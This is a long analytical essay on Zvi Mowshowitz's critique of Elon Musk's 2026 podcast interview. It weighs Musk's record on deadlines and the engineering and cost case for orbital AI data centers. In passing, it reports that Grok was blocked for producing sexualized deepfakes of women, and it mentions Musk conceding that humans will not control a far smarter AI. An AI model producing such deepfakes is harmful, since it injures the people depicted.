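# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Elon Musk's February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison

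## The interview, the commentary and how far Mowshowitz trusts Musk

On 5 February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, cofounder and president of the payments company Stripe, published an interview with Elon Musk that runs two hours and 49 minutes. Twelve days later Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* is now mostly about artificial intelligence, published a point-by-point commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He disputes Musk on data centers in space, how to make AI safe, the prospects of Musk's AI company, China and the US government's finances. Before that, he considers how far anyone should believe something because Musk said it.

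Musk runs Tesla, which makes electric cars and is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, and SpaceX, which launches rockets and sells Starlink satellite internet. His AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. Two of his smaller companies are Neuralink, which develops brain implants, and The Boring Company, which digs tunnels. In 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

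SpaceX bought xAI three days before the interview came out, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to the unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk justified the deal with the promise of orbital data centers, solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips and send their results to Earth. Fortune (2026) pointed out that his announcement left out Grok, xAI's main product, which some countries had recently blocked for producing sexualized deepfakes of women. SpaceX was also preparing to go public and hoped to raise roughly $50 billion, according to a New York Times report cited in *xAI Blasts Off* (2026). So when Musk told his interviewers that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI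 within 36 months, he was also defending a merger he had just closed and, in effect, promoting a planned share sale.

### The two documents

Patel and Collison each released a version of the interview. Patel's appeared on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* as *Elon Musk* (2026). Collison's, titled *Elon Musk on Space GPUs, AI, Optimus, and his manufacturing method*, is episode 21 of his own show, in which he talks to company founders over a pint. According to the timestamps on Patel's episode page, the first 37 minutes are about orbital data centers, another 36 are about Musk's management methods, and 23 are about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The rest covers xAI's business, Optimus, China, DOGE and a chip factory Musk wants to build.

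Mowshowitz's post is harder to read than a transcript. It covers the conversation in a numbered list. Each main entry states something Musk said, usually in paraphrase, and the entries nested under it give Mowshowitz's reply, which ranges from the single word "No" to several paragraphs. Only the text in quotation marks is Musk's exact wording. Mowshowitz omits some points. He abandons the list for the part on alignment and quotes at length, because he thought readers might otherwise doubt that Musk had said such things.

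Mowshowitz's paraphrases are mostly fair, but they shorten Musk's claims and sometimes make them stronger. In the post, Musk says he will have to make gas turbines inside SpaceX and Tesla. In the Cheeky Pint transcript, he says his companies will "probably" have to make the blades and vanes, the parts he considers the bottleneck. The post also puts tariffs on imported solar panels at over 500%, where Musk said "several hundred percent". Neither slip changes an argument, but readers who want Musk's exact claims need the transcript.

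A more important omission is Musk's explanation of why SpaceX built Starship, its giant new rocket, from stainless steel, which takes up a good part of the management discussion. Carbon fiber of the required grade cost about 50 times as much, he says, and his engineers could not make even a small barrel section without wrinkles. At the temperature of liquid oxygen and methane, steel is about as strong for its weight as carbon fiber, though it looks twice as heavy at room temperature. It also tolerates far more heat, so the ship needs less heat shielding. Mowshowitz skips this as hard to excerpt, which is reasonable in such a long post, but his readers miss Musk's most concrete reasoning about something he has built.

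A postscript covers events outside the interview. Staff had been leaving xAI, including people who had worked on safety, and Musk had replied on X to quotations about the departures that Mowshowitz posted there. Musk had also attacked Amanda Askell, the philosopher at the rival company Anthropic who shapes the character of its AI model, Claude.

### Bounded distrust

Mowshowitz titles his opening section "Bounded Distrust", a term he takes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), Alexander imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report on an airport television that a gunman has just shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium. Alexander argues that the liberal should believe the report, and in practice would. Fox slants its coverage and leaves things out, but it does not invent mass shootings. A biased source can cross some lines and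 draw complaints only from people who complain anyway, while crossing others would cause a scandal big enough to threaten its existence. Someone who knows which lines a source won't cross can learn facts from it even if they dislike it.

Alexander goes further with a Soviet example. When the government announces a "good" harvest, experienced listeners notice that it didn't say "glorious" and prepare for famine. The announcement is false, but they can still infer what they need to know because officials exaggerate in the same way every year.

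Mowshowitz replied at length in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022). He accepts the core idea, restating it as a rule that listeners should trust a statement when a lie would have serious consequences for the speaker, but not when the consequences would be minor. He calls the harvest case "bounded lying", in which a source misstates the situation "only by a predictable fixed amount" and a listener can correct for it. He disagrees with Alexander about how far institutions still follow the rules. He thinks they largely did in 1995 but mostly no longer did by 2022, after the pandemic.

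He also lists his reasons for believing the Yankee Stadium report. It makes specific claims about physical facts, and if they were false, people would find out fast and Fox would face serious consequences. The story goes against Fox's political interest, there is live footage, and Fox doesn't usually tell that sort of lie.

Both essays concern news organizations, governments and experts. The method is less reliable when applied to Musk, because it relies on penalties, and Mowshowitz lists among Musk's "superpowers" his ability to say false things and defy securities regulators and get away with it. Musk has not always escaped penalty. In 2018 he said he had secured the money to take Tesla private when he had not. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued him for fraud, he and Tesla paid $40 million to settle, and he gave up the chairmanship. But that was a false claim about the present,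 and a forecast that fails three years later is much harder to punish.

Musk was more careful when discussing a possible SpaceX share offering than when making predictions. Collison asked why SpaceX might go public, and Musk declined to say much. "There's a price to pay for these things," he explained, since regulators can delay a company's share offering if its executives promote it beforehand. Mowshowitz credits him with "admirable restraint". Moments earlier, though, Musk had suggested that SpaceX would launch more AI than everything on Earth combined.

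Mowshowitz says that some kinds of statement from Musk deserve trust "to varying degrees" but doesn't list them. His own tests from 2022 help identify some of them. Musk told his interviewers that two Starship boosters had exploded on the test stand, that the ship had lost many heat-shield tiles on its return flights, and that nobody, including SpaceX, had yet built a fully reusable orbital rocket. These statements pass the tests because they are specific physical claims, outsiders can check much of them, and they go against Musk's interests as he prepares to sell shares in the company. A prediction about the cost of computing in 2029 fails nearly all the tests.

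### How he sorts what Musk says

Mowshowitz dismisses Musk's predictions about dates, writing, "If Elon Musk gives you a timeline on something, it means nothing." He also thinks Musk sincerely believes some things that are very wrong, including a few that are "just kind of nuts". One example from the interview is that Musk seems to base decisions partly on the idea that we live in a computer simulation that is kept running only while it stays interesting.

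Mowshowitz calls other falsehoods "false but useful" because they serve Musk's purposes, and Musk's way of working has produced great companies. The post gives no clear example, but optimistic schedules seem to fit. At other times, Mowshowitz says, Musk is "on tilt", a poker term for playing badly out of anger, and spreads nasty falsehoods that gain him nothing. One example is his attack on Askell, in which he wrote that people without children "lack a stake in the future" and that parents will do anything for their children's happiness. Mowshowitz answers that many parents plainly do not. Askell replied that she intends to have children and already cares about people she is not related to.

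This scheme is weak because it sorts by motive, and motives are hard to see. Mowshowitz admits this when he discusses DOGE, where he cannot tell how far Musk is ignorant, misled by the people around him, confused about economics or malicious. On the power supply for data centers, he says he can trust neither Musk's judgment nor his candor. The difference matters because Alexander's savvy listener can infer the truth from an official who knows how bad the harvest was, but not from one who believes his own announcement. Mowshowitz worries that Musk increasingly believes his own claims, since he is under extreme pressure, flatterers surround him on his own social network, and few people will bring him bad news.

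Mowshowitz also gives Musk more credit than his tone suggests. He writes that Musk "gets some big things right", focuses on what matters, gets into the details and never quits, and that this, with a good deal of luck, can make up for many flaws. He praises Musk for conceding that humans will not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, a point he thinks many people avoid. He likes Musk's technical reviews, where every engineer reports in person and nobody may prepare a presentation. He basically accepts Musk's account of training robots through simulated practice.

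One commenter told readers who had apparently found the post harsh that Musk really had been unimpressive, less sharp than he used to be and weak on hard questions from a generous interviewer. Another agreed and would rather have heard Patel and Collison talk to each other. A third thought Mowshowitz had been too gentle because he took Musk's ventures one at a time. This reader argued that the plan is "One person, every bottleneck" when rockets, satellites, robots, chips and energy are considered together.

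### Musk's deadlines against the record

Musk's own explanation of his deadlines conflicts with the view that they mean nothing. Patel asked whether his companies move fast because staff fear what happens if they miss one of his crazy deadlines. Musk said he aims for the "50th percentile", the most aggressive date he thinks a team has an even chance of meeting, so the work will "be late half the time." He added that work expands to fill a looser schedule.

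Mowshowitz grants that this gets results in some cases. But he would call such dates targets, and thinks people should set them only if they are content to miss them. For AI, he says the approach seems "almost optimized to get us all killed", presumably because a company in a hurry skips precautions.

The largest check of Musk's record so far is *Elon Musk Has Delivered on Few of His Hundreds of Public Business Goals*, which Grind, Ewing and two other New York Times journalists published in June 2026. They went through more than 69,000 of his posts and 19 Tesla investor calls and found 602 business goals with dates. According to NDTV's summary, he met about 19% of them on time, and about 35% came late or never. Some of the remaining goals aren't due yet, so the rest are not all failures, as Ara (2026) noted. Others are too vague to score.

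About 325 of the goals have a known result, and Musk met about 114 of them on time, or 35%. If each date had a 50% chance of being met, he would have met about 163, give or take 9. The shortfall is more than five times that margin. However, this margin assumes that the results are independent, and they are not, because Musk repeats the same promises year after year and one unsolved problem can cause dozens of misses. Musk was also describing the deadlines he sets for his engineers, while the journalists counted what he told the public, so his internal deadlines may be well calibrated even if his public ones are not. The figures do rule out treating a date he gives in public as his even-odds estimate.

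The fullest account of the analysis outside the Times is Chen Jia's *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一* (2026), whose title means roughly that Musk made over 600 pie-in-the-sky promises in fifteen years and kept fewer than a third. Chen reports that 30% were achieved on time, while the figure reported elsewhere is 19%, perhaps because the higher figure allows some delay. The table draws on dates from Chen's account, Electrek's list of the targets Tesla missed in 2025, and *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars. The February 2026 forecast about computer work comes from the interview.

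| Goal | Date Musk or his company gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla cars that drive themselves | First promised in 2016; more than 60 dated goals since | In 2026, rides with no safety driver in Austin, Dallas and Houston; not yet across all Teslas |
| Self-driving on Teslas with the older "Hardware 3" computer | Promised in 2023 | In April 2026 Musk conceded that these cars cannot run the software |
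| SpaceX reaches Mars | In 2011: about 2021, at worst 2026 to 2031 | Not reached |
| Starship leaves for Mars | In 2025: by the end of 2026 | In February 2026 Musk put a settlement on the Moon first |
| Thousands of Optimus robots working in Tesla factories | By the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Tesla Semi, an electric truck | First due in 2019, later in 2025 | Volume production slipped into 2026 |
| AI that outdoes people | In April 2024: smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In February 2026: anything a person can do at a computer by the end of 2026 | In August 2026 he forecast superhuman AI at all digital work by the end of 2027 |

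Musk's forecasts are least informative about when people will land on Mars. In 2011 he predicted a landing in about ten years, and in 2024 he predicted one within five. In 2025 he said Starship would leave for Mars by the end of 2026, but he then turned to the Moon. NASA's most optimistic date for people on Mars is the mid-2030s, later than the date Musk once called his worst case.

People who bought a Tesla in 2016 expecting it to drive itself soon were disappointed, and some later buyers own cars that will never drive themselves. But dismissing Musk's self-driving forecast entirely would also have been wrong, because about ten years later a limited version exists in three Texas cities.

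A forecast is informative if hearing it should change your estimate, even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose an outsider gives an ambitious engineering project a 5% chance of finishing by a certain year, then learns that about a third of comparable goals are met on time once Musk has set a date for them. The outsider should raise the estimate a lot, even though the project will still probably be late. It matters that the goals are comparable, because the 602 goals include modest ones, whose success rate does not apply to a city on Mars.

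The reliability of Musk's promises also depends on the company. The Daily Beast also reported that, of roughly 150 goals for SpaceX, about 32% were met within a year of the promised date, and 19% were met more than a year late or remain undone. The rest could not be scored. More than six in ten of the SpaceX goals with a known result were therefore met within a year of the promised date, though Musk's promises about rockets are much more reliable than those about Mars colonies.

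A listener could correct for the delay, as with the Soviet harvest, only if the delay were steady. MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, a website that calls itself satirical and follows 94 of his forecasts, finds that those that came true late took about twice as long as promised. But only 14 forecasts came true late, while 8 came true on time and 46 failed outright. Doubling the promised time helps only if the thing eventually happens, and failure is the most common outcome on this unscientific list.

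Musk's record also seems to be getting worse. He set 13 dated goals in 2015 and achieved nearly three-quarters of them. Of the 27 he set in 2020, he met fewer than half on time. According to FlowingData (2026), he now makes more promises each year, but the number he achieves has barely changed in five years. Part of the decline may be due to recent goals having had less time to come true late. Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and old friend who once advised Musk informally on Mars, told the Times that Musk cares less and less whether his statements fit reality.

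"Nothing" is therefore too strong, though it is a better rule than taking Musk's dates at face value. His dates show where he is putting money and engineers. He aims for the most aggressive schedule he thinks possible and usually misses it, so each date is best read as the earliest plausible one. On his 36-month forecast for computing in orbit, early 2029 is then the optimistic end of the range. Whether orbital computing can happen at all depends on the engineering and the costs.

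## Whether space will be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months

Musk predicted that orbit would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI" within 36 months of the interview, and perhaps within 30, which means between August 2028 and February 2029. A little later he made a looser claim, calling space "the most economically compelling place to put AI". If companies can't get power on the ground, the looser claim could be true and the first one false, because orbit could be the best place available for a chip while still costing far more than an ordinary data center with a grid connection.

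### The electricity shortage

Musk told Patel that chip output is growing almost exponentially while electricity output outside China is nearly flat, so companies will end up with chips they can't turn on. Utilities take a year just to study a request for a grid connection. Collison asked why data centers don't build their own power plants. xAI did that for its Colossus 2 data center, but Musk said gas turbines are sold out through 2030. He said only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes, and that buyers can get every other part 12 to 18 months sooner.

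Musk has faced this problem at xAI, which had to link up many turbines, ran into permit trouble in Tennessee, and built its plant across the border in Mississippi, with high-voltage lines running back. He also thinks outsiders underestimate how much power a data center needs. Cooling on the hottest day of the year adds 40%, spare generators for maintenance add another 20 to 25%, and the networking and storage equipment draws power too. He estimates that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need a gigawatt of generation, or about 3 kilowatts each.

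Solar power on Earth would avoid the need for turbines, but Musk says tariffs on imported panels are several hundred percent, American factories make very few, and solar farms need land and permits. SpaceX and Tesla are both working towards making 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year. In orbit, he argues, those cells would produce about five times as much power and need no batteries for the night. He says they would also be cheaper to make, since they need little glass and no heavy frames to survive the weather.

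Mowshowitz replies that flat electricity output is "a policy choice", and that the US builds little because of economics as well as regulation. The tariffs support his argument, since a government imposed them and could lift them, and Musk agreed that without them it would be much easier to run Colossus on solar power. But this only shows that the shortage could end. To affect Musk's three-year forecast, governments and utilities would have to change course well within that time.

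*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, confirms much of what Musk says about the grid. In northern Virginia, the wait for a connection is about seven years. Across the main US grid regions, spare capacity beyond peak demand and required reserves shrank from 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects a deficit from 2027.

They compare the fear that power will run out to the peak oil theory of the 1970s, whose supporters expected oil production to hit a ceiling. Instead, prices rose and made new sources worth tapping. Data center builders are already moving to costlier power in the same way, by converting former bitcoin mines, which have grid connections, and installing their own generators. On-site power costs $15–20 million per megawatt to build, against $12–15 million for a grid-connected site. It made up less than 7% of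 new data center capacity in 2025, and Nishball and colleagues expect it to make up half by 2028. It also draws on six or seven separate supply chains, so a shortage of turbine blades does not stop all of it. On their more optimistic count, data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to 338 in 2030.

Power on the ground is therefore getting slower and more expensive to obtain. Musk made a much stronger claim when he told Patel "you won't be able to scale on the ground."

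### Availability and cheapness

Patel began the interview by objecting that energy is only 10–15% of the cost of owning and running a data center, and that most of the rest goes on GPUs, the chips that do the AI computing. Free energy alone would save at most 15%, so a data center in orbit would cost more than one on the ground if extra expenses, such as launch or chips nobody can repair, exceeded that saving.

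When Patel asked about cost, Musk answered, "The availability of energy is the issue." Energy availability is a reason to put chips in orbit, but it does not show that orbit is cheap.

The cost of delay can connect the two claims. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a megawatt of AI computing earns $12–13 million a year, and that getting a 200-megawatt site running six months early is worth $400–500 million. That comes to $2.00–2.50 per watt for half a year, or $4–5 for a full year. Companies already pay extra for on-site generators for this reason, and the same reasoning could justify computing in orbit if the time saved were worth more than the extra cost. Musk did not try to show that it would be.

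### Where the factor of five comes from

Manufacturers rate a solar panel by its output under 1,000 watts of sunlight per square meter, roughly what reaches the ground at noon on a clear day. Sunlight above the atmosphere is 1,361 watts per square meter, so the same panel yields about 1.36 times its rating there. The atmosphere therefore removes about 27%, close to the 30% Musk gave. Night, clouds and a low sun cut the average output on the ground much further. Patel assumed a capacity factor of 25%, meaning that a panel on the ground averages a quarter of its rating. In permanent sunlight, a panel in orbit would produce 1.36 times its rating nearly all the time, so the advantage of orbit is 1.36 ÷ 0.25, or about 5.4.

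Musk's figure is fair for the best orbits, but most satellites do not get permanent sunlight. According to Nishball and colleagues, the International Space Station and most Starlink satellites are in the sun only about 60% of the time, which lowers the factor to about 3.3. An AI satellite in such an orbit would also need batteries to run all its chips in the Earth's shadow. The best choice is a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which follows the line between day and night. It passes through shadow for at most 35 minutes a day, so the factor stays above 5 and a small battery is enough. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts the advantage over a good site on the ground at three to five times.

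Solar power's advantage in orbit saves little money compared with the cost of chips and servers. Musk puts the price of Chinese solar cells at $0.25–0.30 per watt, which he calls "farcically cheap". At a 25% capacity factor, a ground site needs four watts of cells for every watt it uses around the clock, which costs $1.00–1.20. In orbit the cells would cost about $0.20, so the saving is around a dollar per watt, and it shrinks as cells get cheaper. Forethought puts the chips and servers at $25.6 billion per gigawatt, or $25.60 per watt.

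Tariffs and the need for batteries strengthen Musk's case. A 300% tariff would raise the cost of the ground cells to $4.00–4.80 per continuous watt, and a site without a grid connection needs enough storage or backup generation for nights and cloudy weeks. Musk raises his factor from five to ten to allow for batteries but gives no calculation.

Once SpaceX and Tesla make solar cells in America, as Musk plans, the tariff no longer stops them from building solar farms. Collison suggested this, pointing to the empty land in Texas and Nevada, and Musk replied that they were already expanding production as fast as possible. Musk could add that a year's output of 100 gigawatts would power about 25 gigawatts of equipment on the ground but more than 130 in orbit, which is a real advantage for space if cells stay scarce.

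### The cost of launching a watt

Mowshowitz accepts that solar panels work better in orbit, "except for the part where you have to put all of it in space". The launch cost per watt is the launch price per kilogram divided by the satellite's specific power, which is the power it supplies per kilogram of its mass.

Musk told Patel to assume 100 kilowatts per ton, which is 100 watts per kilogram. Launching on SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs roughly $1,500 per kilogram today, so each watt would cost about $15 to launch. The table repeats this calculation for the prices Forethought expects from Starship. The last column assumes a heavier satellite that supplies 30 watts per kilogram.

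| Launch price per kilogram | What it would take | Per watt, at 100 watts per kilogram | Per watt, at 30 watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Falcon 9 today | $15.00 | $50.00 |
| $475 | Starship, thrown away after one flight | $4.75 | $15.80 |
| $250 | Starship, reusing little more than its booster | $2.50 | $8.30 |
| $100 | About 10 flights from each booster and ship | $1.00 | $3.30 |
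| $50 | About 25 flights from each | $0.50 | $1.70 |

For Musk's satellite, the launch price would have to fall to about $100 per kilogram for launch to cost no more than the dollar saved on solar cells. At today's price, launch costs fifteen times that saving and more than half as much as the chips.

Independent estimates suggest that early satellites will be closer to the last column. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of launching a 30.5-kilowatt cluster at $1.6 million. At today's prices that pays for about a ton, so the satellite supplies about 30 watts per kilogram. Forethought equates 145 Starship launches with about half a gigawatt, which is about 23 watts per kilogram at 150 tons per launch. *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid*, from the consulting firm Bain, puts a gigawatt at roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 launches. That implies a higher figure, about 60 watts per kilogram, if each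 rocket carries 17 tons. SpaceX has yet to demonstrate Musk's target of 100.

### Cooling

Space is cold, but a vacuum does not carry heat away as air or water does. A satellite can only radiate its heat as infrared light, and the power it radiates is

P = εσAT⁴

where A is the radiator's area, T its temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), σ a physical constant, and ε a number just below 1 for a good radiating surface. Because temperature enters as a fourth power, a small rise makes a large difference. Musk said that running chips 20% hotter in kelvin would halve the mass of the radiator, and 1.2⁴ is 2.07, so he is right.

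A flat panel that radiates from both sides, with an emissivity of 0.9, needs about 180 square meters to shed 150 kilowatts at 27°C (300 kelvin), ignoring the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. At 87°C (360 kelvin), it needs about 90. But Forethought points out that modern AI chips slow down at around 83–85°C. The coolant has to be cooler still, so its practical limit is perhaps 40–60°C. Musk's solution is a chip designed to run hot. However, Hively (2026) reports in *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* that SpaceX will use Nvidia GPUs for Starmind, its planned constellation of AI satellites. Unless Nvidia makes a version that tolerates more heat, SpaceX will have to wait for the full reduction in panel area.

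Nishball and colleagues call cooling the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit. The Space Station's radiators cover 325 square meters, cost $340–500 million and remove 70 kilowatts of heat, about half the output of one modern rack of AI servers. Forethought is much less worried because those radiators date from the 1990s and run cold, with ammonia leaving them at about −40°C. At 20–40°C, each square meter would shed 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat. If the panels were also made of light carbon fiber, Forethought expects radiators to shed about 175 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 on the Station. Cooling would then be 2–5% of the total cost, less than data centers on the ground spend on it.

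Nobody has flown a radiator like that at the necessary scale. NASA has built and tested carbon-composite radiators on the ground, and Forethought infers about 90 watts per kilogram from the results. If engineers could not improve on the 1990s design, cooling would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, compared with about $3 billion on the ground.

Even Forethought's radiator would make Musk's target of 100 watts per kilogram hard to meet. At that target, a satellite weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt. The radiator would take up 5.7 kilograms of that, leaving 4.3 for the solar panels, chips and everything else. Patel told Musk that the solar array is most of a satellite's weight, and Musk did not dispute it. Cooling looks solvable, but it is another reason to expect heavier satellites than Musk described.

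### Repairs and radiation

GPUs often fail during long training runs, and Patel asked how anyone would service them in orbit. Musk said most failures come early in a chip's life, so SpaceX could run the chips on the ground first and launch the ones that survive. He said the chips are "quite reliable" after that, and he doesn't think servicing is an issue.

Testing chips on the ground would help, but some that pass would still fail later. Nishball and colleagues report that 3–6% of the GPUs in a cluster on Earth need human attention each year. Forethought uses 9%, based on a Meta cluster of 16,384 GPUs that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At 9% a year, a satellite that nobody can repair loses about 38% of its computing power in five years. An operator on the ground can replace a dead chip and keep using its power and cooling equipment. In orbit that equipment goes to waste, so Forethought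 adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. Failures therefore make computing in orbit considerably more expensive, but they don't rule it out.

Musk's argument about radiation is stronger. High-energy particles can flip bits in a chip's memory, but he argues that a few flipped bits don't matter to an AI model with trillions of parameters. Forethought largely agrees about inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, because an operator can reload the model from a clean copy. Whether training can tolerate these errors is less certain, since an undetected one could corrupt the model as it learns. Radiation can also damage chips permanently, but Google found no lasting faults after exposing one of its AI chips to about 20 times the dose that a shielded chip would receive in five years at an altitude of 550 kilometers.

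That result is encouraging, but Forethought describes the research so far as thin, and the test applies to only one altitude. Musk suggested that satellites could escape the Earth's shadow by going "high enough", but radiation gets stronger higher up. Nishball and colleagues still consider shielding an unsolved problem.

Links between satellites may be a harder problem. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data at every step. According to Forethought, today's commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far less than training needs. Patel also raised this problem, and asked why unsolved problems in orbit should be easier than building more turbines. Musk replied, "Again, try doing it and then you'll see," and returned to the turbine shortage.

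Analysts disagree about what orbit would be used for first. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, favors training and other large jobs that can wait, because a slow connection to the ground matters less for them. Bain and Forethought favor inference, because each satellite can handle requests on its own. The weak links between satellites make their view more convincing for the largest models. Inference jobs that can wait, such as processing a large archive overnight, would tolerate the slow connection to the ground and could run on individual satellites. Musk expects most AI computing to be inference, so the limit on training is less of a problem for his plan.

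### What the cost studies find

Nishball and colleagues estimated the cost of a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs on the ground and in orbit, using 2026 technology. Building it would cost $1.4 million on the ground and $4.1 million in orbit. Including running costs and spare chips to cover failures, an hour of one GPU would cost $2.49 on the ground and $10.91 in orbit, more than four times as much.

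Launch accounts for $1.6 million of the orbital cluster's cost. Without it, the cluster would still cost about $2.5 million, because the panels, radiators and other satellite parts cost far more than the building and power equipment they replace. The satellite parts also last only about five years, compared with 15 for a data center on the ground. SpaceX would therefore need to make both launches and satellites much cheaper. It may be the company best placed to cut satellite costs, since it already mass-produces Starlink satellites, but AI satellites need far more power and cooling.

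In their main projection, AI in orbit costs only about 30% more than on the ground by the early 2030s and the same in about 2040. They also model an "Elon Musk" scenario, in which new data center construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and Musk's planned chip factory succeeds. In that scenario, orbit nearly matches the ground on cost in the early 2030s, which is still after his deadline. They describe both projections as optimistic.

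Forethought is more favorable to Musk. It compares the cost of a gigawatt over five years, including $25.6 billion for chips and servers in every case.

| Where the gigawatt runs | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, on-site solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, off the grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
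| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

The orbital figures are also based on the assumption that satellites will get lighter as launch gets cheaper. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, orbit is slightly cheaper than the best option on the ground. At $250, it costs 28% more than a grid-connected site, close to the 30% gap that Nishball and colleagues expect in the early 2030s. The two studies disagree more about when launch will become cheap enough than about what an orbital data center would cost. Forethought, whose study is more favorable to orbit, thinks it could compete on cost within three to five years of the May 2026 report if Starship's development stays roughly on track. That range, 2029 to 2031, begins a few months after Musk's deadline.

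Forethought's figures also count against space being "by far the cheapest" place for AI. In its most optimistic case, orbit saves about 18% compared with the cheapest ground option. Even if launch, solar panels and radiators were all free, the saving would be about 30%, because the chips cost the same wherever they run. Patel raised a narrower version of this objection, which holds as long as chips make up most of the cost. For Musk to be right that it's "not even close", chips would have to become far cheaper, or power on the ground far more expensive.

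A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of the study, *Will we really put data centers in space?*, pointed out that a satellite has to come down after about five years, even if its chips are still useful. The owner of a ground data center can keep running old chips, or replace them early and keep the building and its power supply. That flexibility is valuable when chips improve quickly and nobody knows how long current ones will be worth running.

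Orbital computing could become a real business even if Musk is wrong about the cost. The consulting firm BCG expects satellites to take 10–15% of the AI data center market by 2040. It thinks some customers will pay more for orbit, for instance to process government data that must never cross a national border.

### Where the forecast stands

SpaceX has not yet launched an AI satellite of this kind, but it unveiled the first design, AI1, in June 2026. AI1 has a 70-meter wingspan, 150 kilowatts of computing power and a liquid-cooled radiator, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026), whose headline wrongly implies a launch. That is about as much power as one rack of servers on the ground uses, so a gigawatt would take nearly 7,000 satellites. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026)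 called the economics unproven. Wall's *Another 'Star' is born* (2026) reported that SpaceX named the constellation Starmind later in June.

SpaceX plans the first launches for late 2027. That would leave little more than a year before February 2029 to test the satellites, fix what fails, start mass production and cut the cost by more than three-quarters. Starship also has to become cheap, but SpaceX had never flown the same upper stage twice when Forethought published its study in May 2026.

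SpaceX was more cautious in its 20 May 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Nishball and colleagues quote a passage in which the company says it aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year "over time" and expects orbit to improve the economics of AI. It sets no deadline for either. The company also warns investors about the risks of orbital computing, but such warnings are routine and so are weak evidence of what it really expects. The missing date is stronger evidence, since a filing carries legal risks that a podcast forecast does not. Analysys Mason's *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer* (2026) reads the filing as a sign that SpaceX wants to become mainly an AI infrastructure company, which gives it a reason to keep spending on orbit even if the first satellites lose money.

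Mowshowitz answered the forecast with "No" and added that Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, "says 19%". He did not name the question, but it may have been *Will there be 1GW of orbital data center compute by EOY 2031?*, which later stood at that figure. In May 2026, traders gave a 19% chance that there would be a gigawatt in orbit if SpaceX's satellites counted, a 1.8% chance that other companies would reach a gigawatt without SpaceX, and an 80% chance of neither.

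This market isn't about cost either, and a company could put a gigawatt in orbit at a loss. But if orbit were by far the cheapest place for AI in early 2029, companies would rush to use it, and a gigawatt by the end of 2031 would be very likely. The traders' odds therefore imply a chance of no more than about one in five for Musk's forecast. The odds for earlier dates are lower. In March 2026, Manifold's *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?* gave 4% for the end of 2028, and a related market gave 5% for space having at least 1% of all data center capacity by then. Few people trade in these markets, so the odds are rough. But the cost studies also suggest that Mowshowitz's "No" is very probably right about the date.

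Musk also made a forecast that is nearly due and looks wrong. He told Patel that towards the end of 2026, chips for large clusters would be "piling up" because their owners couldn't turn them on. By June, Nishball and colleagues were reporting that data center capacity and power exceeded what the available chips could use, and they expected tens of gigawatts to spare over the next few years. The shortage was in advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and in the fast memory used with them. AI was on course to take nearly 60% of TSMC's most advanced large production line in 2026 and about 86% in 2027. Some sites may still have chips waiting for a connection, but a general pile-up would have required the market to reverse within six months.

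That also weakens the case for orbit by 2029, because a satellite can supply power but not chips. While chips are scarce and sites on the ground have power to spare, companies have little reason to pay extra to run chips in space. Musk told Patel that chips would be the limiting factor in three to four years, which is when his 36-month forecast ends.

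## Whether hundreds of gigawatts a year could be launched and supplied with chips

Collison asked Musk to compare AI in orbit with AI on Earth in five years' time (February 2031). Musk predicted that by then SpaceX would each year be launching "more AI in space than the cumulative total on Earth". He expected at least a few hundred gigawatts a year and rising. He thought launches from Earth could reach about a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year before rocket fuel became a problem.

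Mowshowitz quotes this forecast without rebutting it, though his rule about Musk's dates applies to it. His later objection is about chips. Musk admits that he doesn't know how to build a chip factory, Mowshowitz writes, but his history seems to have taught him that "You Can Just Build Things". This objection criticizes an attitude that has served Musk well with rockets, and it doesn't show whether his numbers are achievable.

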